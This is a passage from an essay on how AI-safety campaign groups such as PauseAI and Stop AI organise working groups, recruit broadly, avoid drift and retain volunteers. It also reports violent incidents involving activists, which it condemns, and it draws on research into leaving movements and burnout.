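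After the meeting, Amina tells the others which questions the legislator asked and which parts of the briefing he used. Without that report, Dev would never learn whether his three weeks of work had mattered. The group then decides whether to close or take on another task. It might adapt the briefing for a second legislator, which would take less time, with Ben leading so that Amina isn't always in charge.

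Elin decides to leave. She has done what she promised, so she can go without embarrassment, and Amina can ask her again in the spring. Without an end date for the group, Elin might have stopped replying to messages and then felt too awkward to return. The group may still lose members when a task ends, because people who would have come to another meeting out of habit now have to decide whether to stay. Amina should suggest the next task before the last meeting, while everyone is still in touch.

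### Volunteer teams and research projects

Each of PauseAI's international teams has a leader, a list of members, a chat channel, a shared folder and a document setting out its responsibilities. Teams usually hold regular online meetings, and PauseAI gives leaders a separate guide to what it expects of them. Someone who wants to join a team contacts its leader directly, so the leader knows to expect them.

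These teams have named leads and defined responsibilities, but many do work that never ends, such as running social media accounts. They can still divide this work into shorter jobs. For example, a volunteer who agrees to make four videos by the end of March will know when she has succeeded.

PauseAI's sample table of roles for local groups includes a column for hours per week, which is useful because two people who both agree to "handle the media" may have very different amounts of time in mind. PauseAI also advises organisers to hold a team meeting of about an hour every week or month, depending on how much there is to do.

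PauseAI UK's project platform, Catalyse, applies some of the same ideas online. It offers volunteers a set of actions and a path to larger projects. Keen volunteers can also start their own projects and recruit others to them. A volunteer who claims a task becomes its owner, and logging progress makes their contribution visible.

Volunteers can also claim tasks and forget about them. This is worse than leaving a task unclaimed, because others assume somebody is working on it. If a volunteer reports no progress for two weeks, Catalyse could return her task to the list after first asking whether she needs help. The project's other members could also see which tasks depend on hers.

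Two programmes on the professional route organise people into research teams. AI Safety Camp began in 2018 and now works mainly online. People propose and lead projects, and applicants choose which they would like to join. SPAR, which Kairos runs, matches participants with experienced mentors for part-time projects lasting about three months. In both programmes, newcomers start with a research question, a project lead and an end date, which a general invitation to "do AI safety research" would not give them.

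Project completion differs from individual completion. A team of five can lose three members and still finish its project and publish a paper. Another team's five members can all work hard until the last day and find that their idea was wrong. If they go on to better projects, the programme has kept them involved even though they didn't produce a paper.

No comparable figures for AI Safety Camp, SPAR, Catalyse or PauseAI's teams had been found by late November 2026, so it is unknown how many participants finish or are still active six months later. Even with such figures, it would be unfair to compare a selective research programme with a volunteer team that takes almost anyone. The fairest comparison would be between similar newcomers to the same organisation, some in teams with an end date and others in teams without one.

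### How working groups stall

Many working groups stall because nobody is responsible for the next step. For example, everyone at a meeting agrees that the group should contact journalists, but a month later nobody has done it because each person assumed someone else would. Making one person responsible and setting a deadline prevents this, even if several people share the work.

A vague task causes problems more slowly. A group that decides to "look into data centres" may spend weeks collecting articles, because there is always another relevant article. If it instead decides to find out who will vote on a proposed data centre and when, it can stop once it has the answer. A lead who can't describe the expected result in one sentence probably needs to choose a smaller task.

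A third problem is that successful groups often carry on after finishing their work. Members keep meeting because they like one another, or because closing the group would feel like giving up. This is harmless if they know they are now meeting as friends, but if the organisation still thinks they are working on policy, nobody else will take the job. A review every three months would force the group to choose a new task, become a social group or close.

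### Informal elites

Some groups have leaders whom nobody chose. The American feminist Jo Freeman saw this in the women's liberation movement, where many groups rejected formal leadership because they thought the rest of society had too much of it. In *The Tyranny of Structurelessness* (1972), she argued that every group develops a structure, whether or not it admits having one.

In the groups Freeman described, friends talked to each other between meetings and listened more to each other during them, so they could largely settle a question before other members knew it was being discussed. They could do this without conspiring, or even realising that they were in charge. But since nobody had appointed them, the group had no way to remove them, and newcomers couldn't tell how it made decisions. Freeman thought such groups were good at helping women talk about their lives but poor at getting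 things done.

The same could easily happen in an AI group. Its unofficial leaders might be three people who share a flat, or those who can answer Discord messages during working hours. A nurse who reads the discussion after her shift would find that the others had already decided.

Freeman allowed for an exception that closely matches a working group. She wrote that an unstructured group could be effective if it was small, its members were fairly similar and in close contact, they could do one another's jobs, and it had a narrow task, such as organising a conference, that provided the structure. For larger groups, she recommended that members delegate specific jobs to specific people, who would answer to those who chose them. She also recommended rotating jobs, spreading authority widely, and giving everyone access to information, skills and equipment.

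The anarchist feminist Cathy Levine replied in *The Tyranny of Tyranny* (1974), an article for the magazine *Black Rose*. She defended small leaderless groups as a deliberate alternative to the large organisations of the Left, which she thought reproduced the domination they opposed. She argued that people in a small group who trust one another can deal directly with the habits that let a confident person silence a timid one, which electing a chair might not change.

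Freeman and Levine both wrote from experience, and neither compared a sample of groups. Their views conflict less in a group of five than in one of fifty. Five people can notice that one of them never speaks and ask her what she thinks, but in a group of fifty, most members may not know who made a decision, so they need a formal way to find out and object.

### From twenty leaders to a small team

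According to da Rui and Fournes, different members of PauseAI's old leadership team of about twenty came to each meeting. If a random eight had attended each time, on average about three of them would have been at the previous meeting. The other five would have had to reopen its decisions or accept them without having heard the arguments. Anyone who came every time would have gained a lot of influence by remembering what had happened.

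Freeman would have expected an informal elite in this kind of arrangement, though Da Rui and Fournes do not say that one ran PauseAI. The paid executives who replaced the team have defined roles and report to a board that includes PauseAI's founder. Senior volunteers and leaders of national chapters can give their views through an advisory council. PauseAI has also moved its decision-making from Discord to a shared database and publishes its structure.

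PauseAI's new structure lets members see who is responsible for what, which is one of the things Freeman wanted. She also wanted people with authority to answer to those who had chosen them. The structure is not especially democratic in that respect, because an advisory council has less power than members who can vote.

PauseAI ran its first coordinated international campaign within months of the change. But the new team's members were also paid, so they had more time than the volunteers they replaced. The favourable account also comes from people who help run the organisation. It would be useful to know how many former leaders are still active, since some may have cared less about PauseAI once they had less say in it.

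One reason to keep decisions open is that people who take part in a group's deliberations are more likely to commit to the outcome, according to research cited by Andrews and colleagues. Volunteers can leave whenever they like, so an organisation that relies on them needs that commitment more than an employer does. Volunteers also know things that a central team may not, such as which local politician has just changed her mind. In the engaged chapters that Hahrie Han studied, volunteers made real decisions.

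Making decisions openly takes time, though. An hour's discussion among twenty people takes twenty hours of their time in total, nearly a quarter of what Amina's group needed for its whole briefing. People with children or long shifts may also be unable to attend, so a meeting open to everyone can still favour those with free evenings.

A group can limit these drawbacks by involving all its members in only the more important decisions. PauseAI advises local organisers to settle in advance, based on how much is at stake, whether a decision needs unanimous agreement, a majority or just the facilitator's judgement. It also suggests asking each person in turn for their view and keeping a written record. In Amina's group, all five members might vote on the subject of the briefing, while Clara alone decides how to phrase her draft. A member who missed the vote could read the reasons in the notes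 and raise an objection before Clara started writing.

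## How broadly to recruit, and how groups keep their aim

A director of PauseAI Australia, commenting under da Rui and Fournes's post, said that about half the people who join the chapter care much less about extinction than about other AI risks or grievances. This is one person's estimate for a fairly small chapter, but if it is roughly right, many of the people doing a group's work may have joined for reasons its founders consider secondary.

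These recruits make a group larger, and some may come to share the founders' fear. Others may leave once their own concern is settled, or stay and cause drift, in which a group's message or activity gradually moves away from its founding aim. Campaigners and policy writers disagree about whether that risk is worth taking.

### Leicht's case against a mass movement

The policy writer Anton Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), argued that a popular movement would probably do more harm than good. The measures that would make AI safer change with the technology, but people who join a movement commit to a specific demand and may see any change to it as a betrayal. For example, campaigners might demand limits on models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold that identified the largest models in 2023. Developers can now also improve a model by giving it more computing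 power while it answers questions, which a limit on training would not cover.

AI campaigners have no measure like road deaths, which road safety campaigners can use to show their members why it is time to move from seat belts to speed limits. Leicht adds that some apparent victories could backfire. If companies stopped releasing their most advanced models but kept using them internally, campaigners might celebrate while the danger continued out of sight.

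In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a federal bill, partly, Leicht thinks, because opposition to it looked spontaneous. He also worries that if politicians learn that AI safety funders helped create such opposition, they may dismiss it as astroturf (manufactured support that passes for a grassroots campaign) and judge serious researchers by the behaviour of protesters. He would prefer separate groups with narrow causes, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on legislation against child sexual abuse material.

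His main example of a movement's rigidity is the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union. It united people with many different motives behind one policy, but he says their support did not transfer to other issues. The UK Independence Party's share of the vote did fall after the referendum, from 12.6% in 2015 to 1.8% in 2017. But its former leader, Nigel Farage, later returned with a new party, now called Reform UK, which won 14.3% in 2024 after campaigning heavily on immigration. A movement can apparently change its demand if the old and new demands come from the same grievance. This is only partly reassuring for AI groups, because someone angry about a data centre will probably find it easier to support another data-centre law than a treaty on superintelligence.

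### Replies from campaigners

Da Rui and Fournes answer the problem of changing policy with a division of labour in which PauseAI's members demand a pause and policy organisations such as ControlAI work out the details. The demand doesn't specify a number of calculations, so a new training method doesn't make it obsolete. But a loosely worded demand is easier for politicians to satisfy with a law that achieves little, which is one of Leicht's objections.

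They also argue that concern about AI is rising anyway and will find more hostile outlets if nobody organises it. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, a LessWrong post, agrees that an anti-AI movement is already under way and says people worried about extinction should try to steer it. Leicht replied that he also expects such a movement but doubts they can steer it precisely enough. He fears they will help make a pause popular without being able to make it international. The post argues that this is unlikely, since a group with enough influence to popularise a pause would probably also affect its terms.

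How broadly to recruit depends largely on how exact the policy has to be. If any slowdown makes people safer, a small influence over a large movement is worth having. If only a verified international agreement makes them safer, campaigners need far more control over what politicians pass.

*Announcing Humans in Control* (2026) discusses some of the same risks as Leicht, though it doesn't address Leicht directly. The group's volunteers talk about job losses, scams, surveillance and child safety, then connect these to the possibility of losing control of AI. The group admits that people may care about present harms without wanting to organise around that possibility, and that volunteers may promote policies that don't reduce it. It relies on training, community agreements and clear core messages to prevent this. It also expects its trained leaders and local relationships to be useful for new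 targets if circumstances change, a flexibility Leicht doubts a movement can have. The group is less than a year old, so it has had little chance to test this.

Others want a still broader coalition. Alex McCoy, who builds coalitions on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that conversations about extinction won't bring hundreds of people to a protest. He expects the important protests to be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres, problems he blames on unaccountable investors and executives. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, is mainly worried about extinction but thinks campaigners must approach it through other issues, or "side roads". A 2025 poll by Seismic partly supports them, since extinction came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group.

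A reader of that article objected that losing control of an AI is not an extension of losing a job, because an AI out of control acts against the people overseeing it. The reader is right about the mechanism. A law could protect every existing job and still let a company train a superintelligence. Campaigners who recruit people over jobs therefore have to explain the connection between the two risks later.

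### When data-centre campaigns win

Opposition to data centres has already changed policy. According to Mitbestimmung's *Growing backlash in the US against AI*, New York's Democratic governor imposed a one-year moratorium on building data centres that use 50 megawatts or more. The Republican governor of Texas announced a pause until the state had reviewed how data centres affect its resources, and thirteen other states have introduced moratorium bills. Popular pressure can evidently move politicians of both parties. But these measures don't require companies to make their models safer, and a developer can still use its existing data centres or build in another state.

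The campaigners also want different things. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) presents a moratorium as leverage for winning democratic control over AI. A town that gained such control might approve a data centre in return for jobs and cheaper electricity. Someone who fears extinction would still object, because its computers could help train a superintelligence.

The alliance may also be short-lived. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* points out that activists who stop a data centre in their own neighbourhood may lose interest in AI's wider effects. Some opponents of AI dismiss warnings about extinction as industry hype, while some AI safety advocates think complaints about water use are greatly exaggerated.

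However, one bill gives some support to the case for steering the movement. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium on data-centre construction, which Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, called bad policy and worse politics. According to *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, one of his objections is that a popular pause would neglect extinction and so leave out measures such as export controls. But a commenter quoted a clause from the bill that would ban exports of advanced AI chips to countries without laws against AI's dangers, including existential risks. Concern about extinction had therefore influenced a popular bill, though it is much easier to get a clause into a proposal than into law.

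Leicht's position may be closer to PauseAI's than the titles of his essays suggest. In a summary of a later interview with him, ChinaTalk's *How AI becomes a political crisis* says that pausing AI wouldn't work but a coordinated slowdown might.

### The march in London

On 28 February 2026, PauseAI and Pull the Plug led a march past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. Fournes told the crowd that people worried about safety, labour, democracy and art had all concluded that AI should slow down. Transformer estimated 300 people at the peak, and Pull the Plug counted 500 over the day, but a volunteer's account in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) mentions "thousands".

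The speakers had the same mixture of concerns. PauseAI's leaders spoke about extinction, while a lecturer who had won a court case against Apple spoke mostly about corporate power. Three picture-book authors and illustrators had come because they believed AI companies were taking artists' work. Many marchers mentioned data centres and water.

One first-time protester, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone but is otherwise optimistic about AI, had mixed feelings after the protest. They liked walking with others who shared their fear and chanting "Pause AI". But most of the speeches seemed to them like a generic left-wing attack on big technology companies, and they felt personally insulted by a chant telling "techbros" to get back in the basement. They might go to another PauseAI protest, but probably not one organised jointly with a group they dislike.

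Another marcher, sayyesdono, made the opposite complaint in *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, calling the "doomer" rhetoric about highly capable AI the worst possible basis for a popular front. Two accounts can't show how most of the crowd felt, but they illustrate how a joint event can put off people on both sides. A narrower demand can also attract people, as Stop the AI Race's did with Sloan.

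Accounts of the assembly that followed the march also differ. Da Rui and Fournes write that people who had come because of present harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord". The first-time protester saw less agreement. At their table, three people worried mostly about extinction and three about other things. People at another table said they could all agree on letting users hide the AI buttons in apps such as WhatsApp. The final summary mentioned extinction first, but in a long list.

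Neither account is ideal, because the participant admits they had mostly stopped listening by then, and da Rui and Fournes were asking for money. Both could be partly true. Many people may have said they liked the idea of a pause after spending hours among placards demanding one. If the organisers had asked everyone to write down their main demand before the march and again after the assembly, they would know how many had changed their minds.

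The groups' shares of the crowd are uncertain as well. PauseAI UK says they were equal, but another attendee used online sign-ups to estimate that three people had come through Pull the Plug for every one through PauseAI. The choice of speakers may have mattered more than the split, because a few speakers can set the tone for hundreds of people. The first participant guessed that Pull the Plug and the smaller partner groups had chosen most of the speakers.

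*One year of PauseAI UK* calls the march a great success of coalition building. That is fair judging by attendance and press coverage, but the chapter may also have lost some of the people who agreed with it most. Members seem to have noticed this problem. They debated the word "techbro" at length in their group chat, and those who wanted to drop it appear to have won. The partners could agree on speakers and chants before the next joint march, though each would have to give up some of what its supporters want to hear.

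### What becomes of people who join for other reasons

Suppose four groups each recruit 100 people, of whom 50 join because they worry about extinction and 50 because they worry about jobs, data centres or child safety. The table gives invented figures for what might have happened six months later.

| What happened | Extinction joiners still active | Other joiners still active | Other joiners who now put extinction first | Active members who put extinction first |
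|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Most of the others left | 25 | 5 | 0 | 25 of 30 (83%) |
| The others stayed but did not change their minds | 25 | 25 | 0 | 25 of 50 (50%) |
| Many of the others came to share the concern | 25 | 25 | 15 | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| The others stayed and many extinction joiners left | 10 | 25 | 0 | 10 of 35 (29%) |

If an organiser surveyed only current members, the first and third groups would look almost the same. She might conclude that the first group had persuaded its newcomers, when it had lost nearly all of them. To tell the difference, a group has to ask people why they are joining, ask them again six months later, and count everyone who has left.

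None of the AI groups has published such figures. The third outcome seems possible, since many of the anti-abortion activists Munson studied formed their convictions after they became involved. But their first event was usually about abortion, whereas someone who comes to a meeting about jobs has to take up a different cause.

PauseAI's campaign "AI is not just coming for your job" tries to lead people from concern about employment to concern about catastrophic risk. In France the campaign held three simultaneous demonstrations, recruited six partner organisations and collected more than seventy testimonies. These figures show that people will talk about their jobs, but not how many of them went on to worry about extinction.

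How existing members treat newcomers probably matters too. A self-described "normie" (someone from outside the AI safety world) commented on a Transformer article that these organisations make people feel "crazy or ostracized" if they don't share the belief in doom. Someone who came because she was worried about her job would be unlikely to return after being treated that way, and even less likely to adopt the belief.

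PauseAI US welcomes anyone who accepts its proposed solutions, whatever their reasons, its organising director, Felix de Simone, said in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* PauseAI Australia also lets people join for any reason, but concentrates on extinction when it talks to politicians and journalists. If someone raises data centres, its members try to stick to the facts and then return to extinction. This keeps the message focused on extinction, but people who joined over data centres may eventually notice that the group rarely speaks for them.

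### Rules that hold a federation together

PauseAI's founding documents set out its values, mission and public positions. National chapters may add to them but not contradict them. Da Rui and Fournes describe several other ways of preventing drift, each of which leaves local groups with less freedom.

| Rule | How it limits drift | What local groups give up |
|---|---|---|
| A single demand | Newcomers know what they are joining | Making a local issue, such as a data centre, their main cause |
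| A federation charter | Every chapter accepts the same basic positions | Changing a position that their own members reject |
| A revocable brand licence | The global team can stop a chapter using PauseAI's name | Security, since they could lose the name their supporters know |
| A code of conduct | Every member signs the same rules on behaviour | Illegal protest, even if it is peaceful |
| Control of press contacts | Local groups refer regional media to their national chapter, and major requests go to the global communications director | Quick replies and practice in speaking to journalists |

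The rules give chapters more freedom over their demands and campaigns than the table might suggest. In a statement signed by 152 professors, the German chapter asked the government to support red lines for AI, a weaker demand than a pause. PauseAI France ran its own campaign around the G7 summit and packaged it for other chapters to use.

Discussion between chapters can also correct mistakes before anyone needs to enforce a rule. An Australian volunteer suggested guidelines to help ethical investors judge companies by their contribution to catastrophic risk. When a colleague raised the idea at a meeting of national chapters, a representative who had campaigned on climate change warned within minutes that companies might exploit such a scheme, as they had with greenwashing. A chapter working alone might have taken months to notice that risk.

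The brand licence is PauseAI's strongest power, but it has limits. In mid-2026 the global team did not yet control all the website domains and social media accounts that chapters use. Even when it does, a chapter that loses its licence could carry on with the same people under another name. The global team also can't use the licence to enforce its charter on PauseAI US, which is independent. One commenter refused to fund either organisation, partly because of personal attacks by PauseAI US's director on people in AI safety. A PauseAI US employee defended the director for confronting people who work at AI companies.

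Strict rules can also drive volunteers away. A local leader who has to pass every interesting request to someone else may feel less responsible for the group. One compromise would be to train her for interviews, let her give most of them herself, and have her pass on only the most important requests.

### Stop AI's break with PauseAI

Some people have already started a rival group because of PauseAI's code of conduct. Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner met through PauseAI and wanted to use civil disobedience, which the group doesn't allow, according to Morgan (2026) in the magazine UnHerd. They helped found Stop AI. PauseAI lost two committed activists, but it could then truthfully tell politicians that the people blocking doors belonged to a different organisation.

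Stop AI soon had its own dispute about how broad its message should be. Its banners had read "AI Will Kill Us All", but after Matthew Hall became leader in autumn 2025, it began to talk about other harms too. Hall thought people who became too frightened shut down. In November, Kirchner stormed out of a planning meeting, apparently frustrated by the softer message. He later returned and asked for access to the group's money. When Hall refused, Kirchner hit him several times in the head and, by Hall's account, said that "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". Kirchner later apologised, but the group expelled him and he disappeared.

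A member of Stop AI then warned the police that Kirchner might be a danger to people at AI companies, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. Early reports described a threat from an activist, but Stop AI's members told Morgan that they knew of no specific threat. Nobody attacked the offices. Stop AI reaffirmed its commitment to non-violence. PauseAI condemned Kirchner's actions and said it had no affiliation with him, though he and Reichstadter had met through it. Kirchner was still missing in February 2026. His friends said he had been under great stress and was consumed by the thought that AI might harm his sister.

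Stop AI has since moved further from its original message. Wynd Kaufmyn, a member of its leadership council, told Morgan that AI is a "big-tent issue" that includes surveillance, job losses and autonomous weapons, and that for her the campaign was about opposing the establishment. This is drift by the definition used here, though the members chose it deliberately and the change may be good for them. Members of Extinction Rebellion are advising Stop AI's members on how to look after one another.

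### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. According to Transformer, officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about extinction. Within 48 hours, police also arrested two people, who reportedly had no connection to him, over shots fired at the house.

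The man's known link to PauseAI is the 34 messages he reportedly posted on its Discord server over about two years. Anyone can join that server, so posting there doesn't make someone an active member. Transformer does not report that he held any role in PauseAI or that anyone there knew of a plan. PauseAI condemned the attack and "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment".

Some campaigners think apocalyptic messages push vulnerable people toward desperate acts. After Kirchner disappeared, Remmelt Ellen, an adviser to Stop AI, asked people to stop saying that AI might kill everyone by 2027. Transformer's article suggests that organised campaigning may instead reduce violence by giving angry people something useful to do. It points out that decades of climate warnings have led to fewer attacks on oil executives than one might have expected.

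Two cases are too few to settle this question. Kirchner was a founder with plenty to do, so staying busy was not enough to protect him. The man arrested in April may have had little contact with anyone who could have noticed he was in trouble. A group can prepare for both situations by asking experienced members to check on people who seem desperate, and by deciding in advance when a member should call the police, as Stop AI's member did.

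### Do radicals help or hurt moderates?

Sociologists call the most confrontational part of a movement its radical flank. It can help moderate groups by drawing attention to an issue, or damage them by making the whole cause look dangerous. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, a British research organisation, gave Transformer the example of Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads to demand better home insulation. The public disliked the tactic, and the group said it had failed. But Social Change Lab credits the protests with drawing much more attention to insulation, after which more moderate groups won changes in policy.

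Experiments have found a similar effect. In *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg asked people to read about a movement with a moderate group and, in some versions, a radical one. People supported the moderates more when the radicals used extreme tactics, because the moderates seemed more reasonable by comparison. More radical demands did not have this effect.

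Even leaving ethics aside, that does not justify violence. Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock's *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?* (2015) compared campaigns from 1900 to 2006 and found that an armed flank did not, on average, help nonviolent campaigners succeed and tended to reduce participation.

Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates, but only if the public can clearly tell them apart. He doubts that people will distinguish between AI groups, which often share funders and members. The readers in the experiment knew which group had done what, but a busy politician may not know that PauseAI and Stop AI are different organisations.

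The Center for AI Safety seems to have taken this risk seriously. In 2025 it parted ways with Sherman a little over two weeks after hiring him to lead its public engagement. According to Transformer, clips had surfaced of him saying on a podcast that people should respond to the AI race by going to the labs to "burn them down". Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down.

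Neither the lockdown nor the petrol bomb visibly stopped people from joining PauseAI. Its largest march came three months after the lockdown, and its sign-ups surged in the summer after the petrol bomb. These figures are weak evidence about Leicht's main worry, though, because membership records don't show whether legislators have stopped answering an AI group's emails.

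## Why members leave, and what makes others stay

Most people who leave a campaign group don't announce it. They gradually stop coming to meetings, which Klandermans calls passive defection. Active defection takes some effort, such as resigning from a committee. In *Disengaging from political activism*, a review of research on leaving, Simiti (2024) points out that the most visible leavers are those who turn against their old group, while the vast majority go unnoticed. An organiser who judges by the departures she has heard about will probably overestimate how many people leave after a quarrel.

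### Rewards, commitment and a final event

In Klandermans's account, people leave gradually. A member gets less out of taking part than she used to, her commitment weakens, and she starts to think about leaving. She may stay for months before an argument, a defeat or some other event prompts her to go.

Klandermans distinguishes three kinds of commitment. A member may be attached to the group (affective commitment), have put in too much to walk away easily (continuance commitment), or believe that she ought to stay (normative commitment). One kind can make up for the loss of another. In the library campaign, a volunteer whose best friend has moved away may keep running the Saturday stall because she thinks every town should have a library. If the council then postpones its decision by a year, she might stop. The other volunteers would probably blame the council, but she might have put up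 with the delay if her friend had still been there.

This is useful to organisers, who often see only the final event, but it is hard to test because almost any departure fits it in hindsight. Researchers would need to measure rewards and commitment before people leave, but most studies rely on what activists remember afterwards. Leaving has also been studied less than joining. *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (van Stekelenburg and Klandermans, 2023) describes research on it as "almost non-existent" by comparison. Simiti describes a field that has grown quickly since 2010, but many of the new studies concern violent extremists, and most cover a single group or movement.

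### Leaving a group but not the cause

The sociologist Catherine Corrigall-Brown describes four paths an activist can take. A PauseAI volunteer might stay (persistence), move to another group (transfer), stop for two years while her children are small and then come back (individual abeyance), or give up activism for good (disengagement).

A retention table shows only whether someone is still active in one group. A volunteer who left PauseAI for a job in AI safety would look the same as one who had decided that superintelligence was a fantasy, even though only the second has left the wider community. A group could tell the two apart by asking people, six months after they leave, whether they are doing anything else about AI and whether they might come back.

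Freedom Summer is an extreme case of a project that kept few of its volunteers but apparently helped to produce long-term activists. It ended in August 1964, and although some volunteers stayed on in Mississippi, most went home. About twenty years later, McAdam obtained questionnaires from 212 people who had gone and 118 who had applied but withdrawn. In *The Biographical Consequences of Activism* (1989), he reported that those who had gone were still more active politically, had lower incomes and were less likely to be married.

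The volunteers were already the more active group before that summer, so some of the difference would probably have appeared anyway. McAdam tried to allow for this, but a questionnaire can't measure everything that makes one person go and another stay at home.

### What former climate activists say

Few studies compare people who left a group with people who stayed. *Remaining in or leaving climate activism* (Eklöf, Vestergren and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 13 current and 13 former members of Extinction Rebellion in three Swedish cities. The former members had stayed about 17 months on average. Three of them still worked on climate change, through party politics or journalism.

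Some who left had never found a place in the group. One person never got a clear picture of its working groups and said their involvement had fizzled out. Another found the older members very welcoming but never felt like one of them. Others left after conflicts. In one case the group brought in outside mediators, but by then the dispute had gone too far. Extinction Rebellion has no formal leaders, but former members described informal leaders much like those Freeman had seen in the women's movement.

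Many of the former members had friends in the group but left because they no longer believed its protests worked. Some had been counting on mass mobilisation and noticed that the protests had stopped growing. Current members had doubts too, but they judged success differently. Some looked for small gains, such as getting one more passive person to act. Others expected a long struggle before a sudden breakthrough, or felt morally obliged to act whatever the result.

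Teaching people patience may make them stay, but staying may also make people patient, since long-standing members have friendships and an identity to protect. Eklöf and colleagues raise the second possibility, and cite a warning that such patience can stop a group from changing tactics that don't work. Their interviews can't explain why people leave after a first meeting, because the researchers chose current members who had been active for at least a year, and the former members had typically stayed longer than that.

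### How much friendship helps

PauseAI UK says its social events strengthen the sense of community that keeps people involved "for months and years". Most research on movements supports this, finding that people with closer ties to other members tend to stay longer. But the friend who brings someone to her first meeting may not be enough to keep her coming back.

*Civic Engagement and the Canvass* (Fisher and McInerney, 2005) studied people who worked for one of the largest canvassing organisations in the United States. Fisher and McInerney's later article on canvassers' careers, *The Limits of Networks in Social Movement Retention* (2012), questioned whether the social ties that are important in recruiting people also keep them. Canvassers are paid and may leave because of the wages or because university term has started, so the results may apply better to PauseAI's employees than to its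 volunteers. Still, an organiser shouldn't assume that a recruit who came with a friend needs less attention than one who came alone.

For *Sustained Helping Without Obligation* (1995), Allen Omoto and Mark Snyder spent two and a half years following 116 volunteers who helped people with AIDS. Surprisingly, volunteers with more social support in their lives tended to leave sooner. Those with stronger motives for volunteering stayed longer, especially if they hoped to gain something themselves, such as understanding or self-esteem.

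AIDS volunteers with plenty of support elsewhere may have had less need for the company. AIDS also carried a heavy stigma at the time, so volunteers with many friends may have known more people who were uncomfortable with the work. Either explanation could apply to AI groups. Organisers could ask newcomers what they would like to learn or get better at, as well as why they are worried.

Friendship may help most when it comes with practical support. Members of the Plowshares movement, a network of mostly Catholic peace activists in the United States, break into weapons sites, damage equipment with hammers and often go to prison. In *Persistent Resistance* (2004), Sharon Erickson Nepstad used surveys and interviews to study how they keep going. Their communities look after prisoners' children, hold retreats and share religious rituals. Members also believe that God asks them to be faithful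 rather than successful, so a failed action doesn't have to shake their commitment. Few AI campaigners share that belief or would want to live in such a community, but their groups could still help members with childcare.

Members also become more likely to leave when other activists drop out, especially if they are friends, according to Simiti. She cites Rickard Sandell's study of a Swedish temperance organisation. This is a drawback of recruiting several people from the same office or student society, since people who joined because the others did may all leave when one loses interest.

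High retention can even be a bad sign. Simiti describes groups whose members have given up all outside relationships, so the group becomes a "substitute family" and people stay after they stop believing in it. The clearest examples are extremist groups. An AI group should want its members to have other friends, even if some of those friends draw them away.

### Three sources of burnout

The education scholar Paul Gorski and his colleagues describe burnout as the long-term, accumulating effect of stress from activism. Activists whom he and Cher Chen interviewed reported hopelessness and worse mental and physical health. Conflict within a group and despair about its cause can lead to burnout, as can overwork, which people often blame. A volunteer who is being bullied may need quite different help from one who needs rest.

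Overwork is the easiest reason to understand. Chen and Gorski found what they called a culture of martyrdom in some activist communities, where people feel guilty about looking after themselves. Former Extinction Rebellion members told Eklöf and colleagues that the tasks were endless, replacements were hard to find, and nobody told them to stop. But some had worked too much because they enjoyed it. One compared the group to a carnival, which is exhausting to live in every day. Organisers would therefore learn more by asking volunteers how many hours they worked last week and what they cancelled to do it than by asking if they are having fun.

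Conflict can exhaust even a member who volunteers only two hours a week, if she dreads those hours the rest of the time. In interviews with 17 American animal rights activists, Gorski and two colleagues found that infighting and poor treatment by fellow activists contributed to burnout. A month off won't help much if she returns to meetings with the person she was in conflict with. She may need a mediator before the dispute grows, a place on another team, or a leader who will tell the other person to leave.

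Volunteers may despair even when they have free time and like their colleagues. The political scientist Sidney Tarrow argued that disillusionment is greatest when a movement has ambitious aims and achieves much less than people expected, which could easily happen to a campaign for a worldwide ban. Hopelessness is also a symptom of burnout, since exhausted people tend to see everything bleakly. If a tired volunteer says the campaign is pointless, it may be worth asking her again after a holiday before arguing about strategy.

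The animal rights activists Gorski interviewed described activism as their core purpose in life, and Simiti concludes that the most committed people are the most susceptible to burnout. That may be true, but Gorski chose people who had burned out, so his interviews, like Munson's sample of anti-abortion activists, can't show how many equally committed people had a different outcome.

### Dropout in effective altruism

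Effective altruists have tried to estimate how many of their committed members leave. In *Empirical data on value drift* (2018), the charity founder Joey Savoie listed 38 people he had known in the movement about five years earlier. Of the 16 who had devoted around half their time or money to it, nearly half had since stopped, as had well over half of the 22 who were less committed.

Savoie relied on his memory and his own acquaintances, and with 16 people, each one changes the result by about 6 percentage points. A later analysis by the research group Rethink Priorities, using the movement's annual survey, suggested that roughly 60% of people were still involved after four or five years. If members left at a steady rate, about 11% would leave each year, and without new recruits the movement would halve in about six years.

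Surveys of retention have a serious selection problem, because people who leave a movement also tend to stop answering its surveys. Suppose 100 people join and 60 are still involved five years later. If 50 of those 60 answer a survey, but only 10 of the 40 who left do, retention will appear to be 83% instead of 60%. Researchers can avoid this by treating everyone who doesn't answer as a dropout, but then they will miscount members who have changed their email address or are tired of surveys.

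It is also unclear what counts as dropping out. Someone who stops calling herself an effective altruist but spends her career on AI safety has followed Corrigall-Brown's transfer path. Both estimates also predate the November 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was one of the movement's largest donors, so they may understate how many of the more recent members leave. The estimates are still a warning for AI groups, because a large share of committed members seem to leave within a few years even in a movement that asks people to plan their whole careers around it.

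### What may be different about AI

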